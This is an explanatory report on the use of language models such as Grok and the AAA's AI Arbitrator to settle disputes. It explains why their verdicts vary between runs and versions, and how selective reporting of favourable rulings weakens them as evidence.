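# Language models as arbiters of contested disputes: when a verdict is evidence, and which safeguards make it so

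## What does it mean to use a language model as an arbiter?

A language model is a computer program, trained on a large body of text, that writes replies to what people type. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on language models. People who disagree about something increasingly ask a chatbot who is right and publish the answer as though a neutral party had ruled. In this role the model is an *arbiter*. Its answer is the *verdict*, which may be a winner, a yes or no, or a score for how likely a claim is. The person who publishes the verdict to support a position is the *claimant*.

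The verdicts people get from language models range from casual replies on social media to binding rulings on building contracts. A verdict depends on the model, the wording of the question, the documents supplied and chance, so the same dispute can produce opposite verdicts. A reader who sees only one verdict usually cannot tell how many others the claimant obtained or could have obtained.

### How a model produces a verdict

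A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a score for every possible next token. The software converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens.

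Suppose a model is about to give its ruling and can choose between only two words, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. It writes "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks the higher-scoring word almost every time. Chatbot apps seldom show users the temperature setting.

Chance also affects the verdict long before the model states it. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and each token of it changes the scores of the tokens that follow. A reply that happens to open with casualty figures may reach a different verdict from one that opens with the weaknesses of the data. Asking the identical question again, called a *reroll*, may therefore produce a different verdict.

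The model reads more than the user's question, the prompt. The company that runs the chatbot normally puts its own instructions before the prompt, where the user can't see them. These set the tone and may cover how to handle controversial subjects. The app may also add earlier messages and stored notes about the user. If web search is on, the software adds passages from web pages, so the verdict depends partly on what the search found that day.

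A model's verdict depends heavily on the text it is given. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes work by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, who found that the models they tested graded claims poorly from built-in knowledge and still poorly with web search, but did better when given well-chosen evidence. A claimant who picks the documents can therefore make the verdict more or less reliable.

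In June 2025, X users repeatedly asked Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), Grok placed the airport in Beirut in some replies and in Gaza or Tehran in others, and sometimes cited on-screen text that the video did not contain. Someone who read only one reply would not have seen that others disagreed with it. The requests were not exact repeats, because wording and surrounding messages can change from one request to the next.

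Companies also replace their models every few months. Three members of Kleros, a platform on which crowds of human jurors settle disputes, ran 99 real customer complaints against a cryptocurrency exchange through two successive versions of Claude. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports that 11 of the 99 rulings changed, although the instructions and case files stayed the same. Ten of the 11 switched from favoring the customer to favoring the company. Kleros has a commercial interest in how people choose arbiters, but the direction of the change is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits the written reasoning, in which the newer version required more proof from the customer.

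The *configuration* is everything fixed before a run: the model and its version, the settings, the prompt, the order of the two sides, the documents supplied and the form of the answer. A reroll is another run with the same configuration. A new model version changes the configuration, sometimes without the user noticing.

### Three kinds of dispute

Some disputes have answers that will be known later. Two people may disagree about whether a city will record fewer than 40 traffic deaths next year, and the police figures will settle it the following January. An arbiter that rules on many such questions builds up a record that anyone can score, much as bettors do in prediction markets.

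Other disputes are settled under rules that both sides have accepted. For example, a contractor and a client may have signed a contract that sends their disputes to an arbitrator. No later event shows whether the arbitrator's ruling was correct. The ruling still has force, even when one party thinks it is wrong, because both agreed on who decides, what evidence counts and what happens afterwards.

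In a contested dispute, the evidence or the standard for judging it is in question. Researchers may disagree over whether a policy caused a change, or everyone may accept the facts but disagree over whether they amount to "hate speech". *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which a user asked Grok to choose between three Nigerian presidential candidates strictly on competence, capacity and credibility. Grok gave Peter Obi a narrow edge. The user never said how to weigh the three criteria or what would count as meeting them, so the standard was still in question.

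Contested disputes are the hardest for an arbiter because no later result can correct the verdict, and the loser never agreed to be bound by it. A good record on checkable questions helps less than it seems to, since questions become checkable largely because people agree on what would answer them. The arbiter also has to choose a standard before it can rule, and it often does so without telling anyone. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes this as a model selecting one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. The paper notes that courts and agencies do the same thing, but through procedures with identifiable authors whom people can challenge. It also suggests that people tend to take a model's reply as the final answer, where they might treat a friend's opinion as one input to their own thinking. The paper bases this last point on how models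 present their answers and does not test it.

The boundaries are not sharp, because a contested dispute can arise within an agreed procedure. In one of the Kleros cases, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been unused since 2022, and the exchange produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version of Claude found a strong sign of fraud and ruled for the customer. The newer version found the exchange's defence weak but still ruled for the exchange, because the customer had not proved the case. Both versions had the same decision rules, but the rules left room for different readings of the burden of proof.

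### Who uses AI arbiters now

Grok is the most visible arbiter because it answers in public. Its maker opened it to all X users in December 2024, according to the German broadcaster DW, and anyone can now bring it into an argument by tagging its account. In its first six months of answering tags, the most common message to it was "@grok is this true?", according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) looked at the months from February to September 2025 and counted 1,555,275 posts in English that asked Grok or Perplexity to check a claim, a figure revised from 1,671,841.

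Users ask language models both to check claims and to pick the winner of an argument, which are different tasks. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sorted 169,137 requests to Grok from March to May 2025 by purpose. Verification made up 17.8% and debate 12.5%. The debate category includes "Who is right?" as well as requests for Grok's opinion or for supporting arguments. Four in five requests were replies in an existing thread. Migliarini and colleagues, who collected 182,707 threads from March to October 2025, concluded that users often treat Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in polarised political arguments.

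Users were still asking Grok to verify posts in 2026. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a 10% sample of verification requests from January and February, which contained 47,899 requests. Among the posts on which Grok gave a clear true or false verdict, it ruled 51.4% true. Only 30.4% of its answers named or linked a source, while 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches and the rest offered no support. Some users had no real question and were mocking an opponent, which is also a way of using an arbiter.

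Arbitration bodies have taken up models more cautiously. Arbitration is a private substitute for a court, in which the parties agree to be bound by a neutral person's ruling, called the award. The American Arbitration Association, one of the best-known providers, opened an "AI Arbitrator" on 3 November 2025, initially for two-party construction disputes decided without a hearing (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool that a major arbitral institution had deployed to generate awards, and reported that the association had trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. Another firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), defended the narrow scope, arguing that such cases are mostly small, their contracts follow familiar patterns, and a full arbitration can cost more than the claim is worth.

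The service now also covers commercial cases, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, but it is still limited to two-party disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in. They file their arguments and evidence, the model summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The model then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, finalises and issues.

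It is harder to tell how much the human arbitrator decides. According to the American Arbitration Association's website, only the human decides the case. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI Arbitrator, and the human may approve, edit or rewrite any part of this draft. Both descriptions allow the human to do anything from deciding the case afresh to signing the draft unchanged. The parties never see the draft, so they cannot compare it with the award they receive.

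Courts have begun to face the same difficulty outside the association's scheme. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, which Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes as the first case of its kind, a party asked a court to decide whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the job. A Canadian decision set aside an award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect overreliance in an award that has no invented citations to reveal it.

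Demand for the AI Arbitrator looked low at first. It had issued no award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association's savings figures are best read as estimates until it publishes the underlying cases. On its page, the association cites "early results" of 20–25% less time and at least 35% less cost, almost exactly what it projected in 2025 before any case had finished. It also told Bloomberg Government that cases could fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 40–50%.

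The American Arbitration Association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which takes a submission from one party and returns a simulated, non-binding decision for use in planning and settlement talks. The association's June 2026 article, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, warns against confusing the simulator with the AI arbitrator. Someone who types one side of an argument into a chatbot and posts the result on social media is in effect running a simulator and presenting its output as an arbitration.

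### Why people want one

Language models appeal as arbiters because an answer costs little or nothing and arrives in seconds. Wack and Warren found about thirty Grok answers for every questioned post that carried a displayed Community Note, a correction written by volunteers on X. Grok will also confirm that a post is accurate, which Community Notes cannot publicly do under X's rules. In formal disputes, lower costs could allow hearings for small claims that would otherwise get none. Filing under the AI-led rules costs $2,500, including the human arbitrator's pay.

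A model also has no friends in the dispute, no money at stake and no reputation to protect. In *LLM-judged policy debates*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes debates judged by models. He thinks models attract fewer accusations of political bias than experts do, though one reader replied that all sides routinely accuse models of it. The companies that build the models do have interests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite reports that Grok 4's answers tracked the posts of Elon Musk, whose company built it. Still, someone who wants an outsider's view of a dispute will rarely find a person with less at stake than a model.

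Both sides of a dispute can consult the same language model, which is rarely possible with a human expert. An opponent who doubts the verdict can ask the question again within a minute. Human fact-checkers are also an imperfect standard, since they often disagree with each other. On 188 posts that Renault, Mosleh and Rand gave to professional fact-checkers, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). A model's verdicts can also change people's beliefs. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans by the same researchers, reading a model's fact-check improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

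### The congestion-charge dispute

The calculations in later sections use an invented case. A city starts charging drivers to enter its centre. It recorded 50 traffic deaths in the year before the charge and 42 in the year after. The claimant says the charge reduced traffic deaths, and an opponent denies it. The claimant asks a chatbot, gets a favourable ruling, and posts a screenshot of it.

This is a contested dispute. If yearly deaths vary like counts of rare, independent events, the difference between the two years has a standard deviation of about √(50 + 42), or 9.6, so a fall of eight could easily be chance. Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the charge. The disputants may also disagree about whether to count deaths only in the charging zone or across the whole city, which would include any deaths caused by diverted traffic.

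Real claimants behave much like this. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a woman who was criticized for a post that based an argument on a survey of rural schooling. She responded with a screenshot of Grok's reply to another user, which described her post as having "no agenda, just numbers talking". Someone else then asked Perplexity.

The congestion-charge screenshot shows a question, at most, and an answer. It leaves out:

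- which models the claimant tried, in which versions, and how many rerolls each one got;
- the other wordings the claimant tried, since "Did the charge save lives?" and "Is there proof that the charge reduced deaths?" set different tests;
- whether the opponent's case went in at all, who wrote it, and which side came first;
- the documents supplied, and whether web search was on;
- earlier messages, stored notes about the user and the company's hidden instructions;
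- whether the arbiter could answer "unclear" or had to pick a side;
- whether the claimant argued with an unfavourable ruling until it changed;
- whether the claimant would have posted a defeat.

Most of these are *degrees of freedom*, choices a claimant can make in getting a verdict, each of which offers another chance of a favourable one. The options multiply, so four models, five wordings, two orders of the sides, three sets of documents, and search on or off give 240 configurations, even if each is run only once. A claimant can benefit from this without being dishonest. Someone who rephrases a question because the first answer "missed the point", and stops when an answer seems sensible, has searched through configurations without meaning to.

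Scientists know this problem from their own work, and three of their terms appear below. *P-hacking* is trying several analyses of the same data and reporting one that reaches statistical significance. By convention, a result is usually called significant if it would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Each extra analysis raises the chance of a false finding, and readers who see only the published one cannot correct for the others.

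*Preregistration* is a public, dated commitment to a procedure, made before anyone can know its result. The claimant in the congestion-charge dispute would post the configuration, the number of runs and the rule for counting them before asking the chatbot anything.

*Multiverse analysis* means running every reasonable version of an analysis and reporting all the results. Here the claimant would run all 240 configurations and report how many favoured each side, instead of publishing one screenshot.

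## When does an arbiter's verdict count as evidence?

A verdict is evidence for a claim when an arbiter is more likely to give it if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of this evidence, is the probability of the verdict if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A verdict with a ratio of 1 gives readers no reason to change their minds.

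Suppose an arbiter rules for the claimant in 70% of disputes where the claim is true and in 30% of disputes where it is false. A single favourable verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. In practice, nobody can measure these rates directly when the truth is in dispute.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a reader multiplies their odds before the verdict by the likelihood ratio, here 2.33. Someone who thinks the congestion charge is as likely as not to have reduced traffic deaths starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 2.33 to 1, or a probability of 70%. Someone who starts at a probability of 20% ends at 37%. Both have responded correctly to the same verdict, and the second should still think the claim is probably false.

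The same reasoning applies when the arbiter gives a score, so a reader whose chatbot rates a claim 80% likely should not simply adopt that figure. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024), a forensic-science paper, argues that people who receive an expert's opinion should work out their own likelihood ratio for it. For a chatbot, that means comparing how often it gives such a high score to true claims and to false ones. A chatbot that answers "80%" to almost any plausible claim provides very little evidence.

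A claim can also be false in several ways. Deaths in the city may have fallen by chance, or because cars became safer everywhere. A model given only the two yearly totals, 50 and 42, cannot tell safer cars from a working charge, so it will rule for the claimant equally often in both cases. Its verdict therefore has a ratio of 1 against the safer-cars explanation, even if the average over all the rivals is 2.33. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo warns about this kind of comparison. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) takes an example from her opponents, in which one white swan overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" but does little to rule out the possibility that 30% or 60% are white.

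### Publishing the best of several tries

The claimant in the congestion-charge dispute may have tried several configurations and posted one favourable ruling. If so, the screenshot tells a reader only that at least one try favoured the claimant.

Let *k* be the number of tries, and suppose that they are independent. If the charge did reduce deaths, each try goes against the claimant with probability 0.3, so all of them do with probability 0.3ᵏ. The claimant therefore gets at least one favourable verdict with probability 1 − 0.3ᵏ. If the charge did not reduce deaths, each try goes against the claimant with probability 0.7, and the chance of at least one favourable verdict is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The likelihood ratio of the screenshot is

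(1 − 0.3ᵏ) / (1 − 0.7ᵏ).

| Tries | Chance of a favourable verdict if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader who began at 50% ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% | 1.78 | 64% |
| 3 | 97% | 66% | 1.48 | 60% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83% | 1.20 | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

Extra tries help a false claim more than a true one, because a false claim's chance of winning rises from 30% on the first try to near certainty, while a true claim's chance starts at 70%.

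The tries can come from different people. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, derived the general form of this expression for separate teams studying the same question. In his example, a genetic study has a 60% chance of detecting a real association and a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a positive result multiplies the odds that the association is real by 12. If ten teams run the study and at least one reports a positive result, his formula gives a multiplier of only about 2.5, even if every team behaved properly (the paper prints a probability that implies 1.5). The same thing happens when ten strangers each ask a chatbot once about the congestion charge and only the favourable replies spread.

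Readers seldom know how many tries a claimant made. Someone who thinks one try and ten tries equally likely should first average the probabilities of having a favorable verdict to post, separately for true and false claims, and then divide, which gives 0.85/0.64, or 1.34. Averaging the two ratios instead would give 1.68, which is too high because a claimant with a false claim is far more likely to have a favorable verdict to post after ten tries than after one.

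Reporting every run restores the lost information, which may count against the claim. If exactly one of five runs was favourable, the ratio is (0.7 × 0.3⁴)/(0.3 × 0.7⁴), or 0.08, which is about 13 to 1 against the claim. At least four favourable runs out of five would give a ratio of 17 in its favour. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's formula in this way, from at least one positive study to any minimum number. They found that a few repeated positive results can raise confidence considerably, but only if researchers also report the negative ones.

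All these figures depend on the tries being independent. An arbiter that is wrong about 30% of false claims might have a 30% chance of error on every run, in which case the table applies. Or it might always be wrong about the same 30% and right about the rest. Asking again would then never turn a defeat into a win, and the screenshot would keep its ratio of 2.33 however often the claimant tried.

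Real arbiters fall in between. Suppose half the time all the runs agree, and half the time they are independent. The best of five tries then has a ratio of 1.50 instead of 1.20, and even with unlimited tries the ratio is still 1.31. But correlation also makes honest repetition less useful. Five favourable verdicts out of five have a ratio of 69 if the runs are independent, but only 2.33 if every run is bound to agree with the first.

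Switching models often gives claimants another chance at the verdict they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested 20 models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, all presumably written by people. In 73.9% of cases where a configuration produced a false result on one model, it did not do so on the next model released. The figure was 72.7% for the other task, which compared the calories in food diaries.

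### Judging the procedure as well as the report

Suppose two claimants post identical screenshots of a verdict in their favor. The first asked once and would have posted the verdict even if they had lost, while the second tried five configurations and would have posted any win. If the tries are independent, the first screenshot has a likelihood ratio of 2.33 and the second has a ratio of 1.20.

Repeating the published question also doesn't reveal whether the claimant chose the configuration for its result. Thomas and colleagues point out that a configuration chosen this way may well give similar results when someone else runs it. An opponent who gets the same answer learns that the configuration favours the claimant, but not how many other configurations the claimant rejected.

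The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the general problem with a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. In Yudkowsky (2007), *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the arguer may say only true things but can leave things out. The companion essay *The Bottom Line* contrasts this arguer with a curious inquirer, who examines the boxes before writing a conclusion. The arguer's conclusion depends on which owner paid more, not on what is in the boxes. A claimant who will keep asking until they get a favorable verdict is close to the arguer's position, even if the screenshot they eventually share is genuine.

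Undisclosed choices can make false positives, findings of an effect where none exists, much more common. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated researchers who could choose between two outcome measures, collect more data after a disappointing result, adjust for gender or not, and drop one of three experimental conditions. Each choice looks reasonable by itself, but together they raised the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to 60.7%. If a test has a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. At a false-positive rate of 60.7%, the ratio cannot exceed 1.65, even if the extra choices make the test certain to detect a real effect.

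Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment which "found" that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger. They got this result by checking the data as they went, leaving out the results for a third song, and adjusting for the age of each student's father. They argued that researchers produce such findings without malice, because they face ambiguous choices, want a particular result, and persuade themselves that the choice which produced it was right.

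Language models add more choices of the same sort. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models label texts from published social-science studies and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. By picking a model and one of a few paraphrases of the prompt, they could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Even without deliberate picking, the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. These percentages don't carry over to single rulings, because each finding was built from many labels, but a claimant can also choose the model and the wording.

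### One question, chosen after seeing the data

A claimant can distort the evidence even when they ask the arbiter only once. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes researchers who run a single analysis but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. They have not searched through results, and they may believe that their theory dictated the analysis. But a broad theory fits many possible patterns, and the researchers choose which one to test based on the data.

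In the congestion-charge dispute, suppose the charge did nothing and deaths and serious injuries each had an independent 50% chance of falling. A claimant who decides in advance to ask about deaths will have a favourable figure 50% of the time, while one who looks at the statistics first and asks about whichever measure fell will have a favourable figure 75% of the time. The second claimant can truthfully say "I asked once", but a reader who hears this will still overrate the verdict.

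A likelihood ratio must account for what the claimant would have done with other data, even though, as Gelman and Loken concede, it may seem unfair to criticise people for that. The probability of seeing the report if the claim is false depends on all the ways the statistics might have come out and on the question the claimant would have asked in each case.

### Severity

Mayo turns the concern with procedure into a general rule, the *severity requirement*. Data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have found it false if it were false. One run of the example arbiter is a modest test, since it rules against a false claim 70% of the time. When the claimant publishes the best of five independent tries, a false claim fails only if it loses all five, which happens 17% of the time. With ten tries the figure is 3%, so the claim has hardly been tested.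 Mayo calls such cases "Bad Evidence, No Test" in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018).

Mayo offers severity as an alternative to Bayesian measures of evidence, and the two can disagree even when a claimant reports everything. Suppose two claimants each disclose ten independent runs, six of them favourable. One planned ten runs in advance, while the other stopped once favourable runs outnumbered unfavourable ones by two. Many Bayesians hold that the likelihood ratio contains all the evidence in the observed data, and it is (7/3)², or 5.4, for both claimants. Mayo also considers how often each procedure would produce such a good result if the claim were false. That is 5% for the fixed plan and 18% for the other, so by severity the second report is weaker evidence.

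A Bayesian can answer that 18% is 1 divided by 5.4, so the likelihood ratio already limits how often someone with a false claim can succeed by waiting for a lead. The two sides disagree less when the reader has only a screenshot, because the reader has then observed only that the claimant posted a win, and the probability of that depends on the hidden tries under either theory.

### Verdicts that repeat the consensus

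The value of a verdict also depends on what the reader already knows. Because language models draw on published text, a verdict may simply repeat what most published sources say. That can be useful to a newcomer, but a reader who has already taken those sources into account learns almost nothing from it, and would count them twice by treating the verdict as an independent opinion.

Suppose that published research on a question like the congestion charge reaches the right answer 80% of the time. A reader who starts at 50% and learns that the research favours the claim moves to 80%. Suppose also that a model repeats the majority view 95% of the time, regardless of who is right. For a reader who doesn't know the research, a favourable verdict has a likelihood ratio of 3.35 and raises 50% to 77%. The informed reader already expected that verdict whether the claim was true or false, so the ratio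 is 1 and this reader should stay at 80%. Multiplying the odds by 3.35 would wrongly raise that to 93%.

Econlib's blog post *The Bayesian Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that someone who receives an article in favour of a claim should ask whether its evidence is stronger or weaker than expected. Similarly, an arbiter's verdict should change a reader's confidence little if the reader expected it. If a model that normally endorses the consensus does so hesitantly and with thin support, a reader who knows its tendency has some reason to become *less* confident in the consensus, even though the verdict favours it. Asking several models adds little evidence if they all learned the consensus from the same sources.

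### Reasons the reader can check

When an arbiter gives a reason that readers can check themselves, they don't need to know how often the arbiter is right. In the congestion-charge dispute, for example, the reason might be that a fall of eight deaths is smaller than the standard deviation of 9.6. Readers can confirm that figure with a calculator, and those who know some statistics can judge whether the formula behind it suits the case. It also doesn't matter how many tries produced the reply, because finding an arithmetical error only on the hundredth attempt doesn't make it any less of an error.

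Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in the diamond story, where a buyer who can examine the box does not need to rely on the arguer. A bare verdict gives the reader nothing to examine. Most of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren sampled were close to bare verdicts, since they named no source.

Checkable reasons still have limits. Showing that a fall of eight could be due to chance removes one argument for the charge, but it doesn't show that the charge failed. A claimant can also publish every real mistake in the opponent's case and leave out their own. Readers can verify each listed mistake, but they can't tell what a search of the claimant's case would have found. Some reasons also look checkable but take data or training to follow that most readers lack.

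### Human experts are selected too

A defender of AI arbiters can object that none of this is unique to machines. Lawyers have long been able to consult several experts and present only the most helpful one to a jury. Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, calls this "expert mining" and shows that it is statistically equivalent to repeating a test until it gives the wanted answer. If a test finds contamination in clean soil 5% of the time, 15 repetitions give a better than even chance of at least one false alarm, and 100 make it almost certain. American federal court rules largely shield non-testifying experts from the other side's questions, so opponents may never learn how many were consulted.

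The objection is logically right, but cost makes a large practical difference. Robertson (2014) notes in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, a reply to Gelbach, that a second soil test may cost almost nothing, while a second expert charges hundreds of dollars an hour and needs several hours just to learn the case. This expense limits expert mining. A language model is much more like the soil test. A claimant can ask it the congestion-charge question dozens of times in an evening, and nobody has to cross-examine the chosen reply as they would a witness in court.

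Low cost also helps honest claimants and their opponents. Few litigants could afford twenty experts and a full report of what each one thought, but almost anyone can run a model twenty times and publish all the verdicts. Even conflicting results can be informative if readers know the arbiter's error rates. In Gelbach's example, a soil contamination test has a 5% false-positive rate and a 20% false-negative rate. If the soil starts with a 50% chance of being clean, one positive and one negative result lower that chance to 23%, because the negative is more likely to be the mistake. With the 70/30 arbiter, one win and one loss leave the odds unchanged. Robertson doubts that anyone knows such error rates for most expert opinions, and the same doubt applies to models ruling on contested disputes.

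Counting tries can also fail to reveal selection. Robertson argues that a competent lawyer often doesn't need to try several experts, because their track records show in advance who will help. He cites a study of doctors who often testified about brain injuries at birth, in which only 21% split their testimony nearly evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. Similarly, a claimant who already knows which model tends to favour congestion charges can ask that model once, disclose the entire exchange, and still have chosen the verdict.

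## How often does the verdict change when the same question is run again?

Current models give the same verdict nearly every time on most questions. On some close questions, however, the verdict can split almost evenly, and a claimant who dislikes a ruling can often get the opposite one by running the question a few more times. The *minority share* measures this variation as the fraction of repeated runs that disagree with the most common verdict. For example, an arbiter that rules one way in 43 of 50 runs has a minority share of 14%.

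### Why identical requests get different answers

In ordinary chatbot use, most of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. A temperature of zero should remove that randomness, but in practice the output still varies.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

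The order changes because companies process many users' requests together in batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches. This alters the token scores only slightly, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from different text.

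The lab sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, but a small difference early in an arbiter's reasoning can lead to a different ruling.

Providers also change their systems. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that hosted models drift after updates, sometimes without notice. Users can rarely tell such a change from chance variation. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 23, 26 and 29 out of 30 in three runs on flawed engineering problems, then 12 in a later run. The researchers could not determine whether Anthropic had changed the model or its scores varied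 more than the first three runs had shown.

### Making the output repeatable

Engineers can now remove the rounding problem, but this slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, later cut the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text the fast way, then checking it and redoing whatever fails the check, so that only requests needing repeatable output are slowed.

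These methods are not yet standard. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt them, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still listed model judges among the systems built on the wrong assumption that output is repeatable. Some services let users fix a seed, the number that starts the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this makes the draws repeatable but does not remove variation caused by rounding.

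If a model's output were fully repeatable, an opponent could confirm that a published configuration produces the published verdict. But repeatability would not show how close the verdict was, and a claimant could still try for a different verdict by changing a word of the prompt.

### Fifty runs of the same comparison

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of answers to 29 questions in areas such as writing, coding, reasoning and ethics. Each model judged each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1 and could pick either answer or call a tie.

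The minority share averaged 13.6%, but few questions were near that average. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, while 28% of questions were above 20%. Yagubyan divided the questions into 14 stable ones, which averaged 2.9%, and 15 unstable ones, which averaged 23.6%. One reasoning question reached 56%. A minority share above half is possible only because a tie counts as a third outcome.

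Yagubyan also calculated how many runs a majority vote needs to match the verdict of all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. Three runs reached about 90% and eleven reached 95%, averaged over all the questions. The unstable questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. The study had no answer key, so these figures show only how well a few runs predict the same model's usual verdict, although the paper describes the minority verdicts as "incorrect".

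Three features of the design limit what the 13.6% can tell us about AI arbiters today:

- Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers between runs, so the figure mixes sampling noise with any preference for the answer shown first. The paper also uses "A" both for one particular answer and for whichever came first, which makes the two effects hard to separate. They can differ greatly in size. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open models repeated their verdicts on all 100 test pairs when the order stayed the same, but changed 19 to 47 of them when it was reversed.
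- Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. This makes verdicts less stable than they would be in a typical comparison, though contested disputes are often close too.
- Both models were cheap when they came out and are now well behind the best.

At a temperature of zero, with ten runs per question, the average minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one question still split evenly.

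### Newer models

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four newer models at a temperature of zero, running every comparison ten times with the answers in the same order. The paper's "flip rate" is the chance that two runs of the same comparison disagree. This is higher than the share of runs that give the minority answer. If one run in ten differs from the rest, for example, the minority share is 10%, but 20% of the possible pairs of runs disagree. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on the test set.

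Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on the test set Arena-Hard and gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the comparisons. The rest were spread fairly evenly from 9–1 to 5–5 splits, which implies an average minority share of roughly 3.5%. That share is no better than GPT-4o-mini's at the same temperature, although the two studies used different questions.

Ayyagari also found that this noise largely averages out over hundreds of comparisons. No candidate model switched between beating the reference model overall and losing to it from one run to the next. This averaging doesn't apply when a claimant posts a single ruling.

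Results for later models are similar. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (2026) ran each of 100 compliance and data-operations cases three times on both GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning on and default sampling. Final decisions agreed about 94–95% of the time, but the evidence the models retrieved varied much more, so two runs can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

Stability also depends on the kind of question. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested several models five times on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the same answer all five times on 92–94% of the questions. Those questions have settled answers, which real legal disputes often lack.

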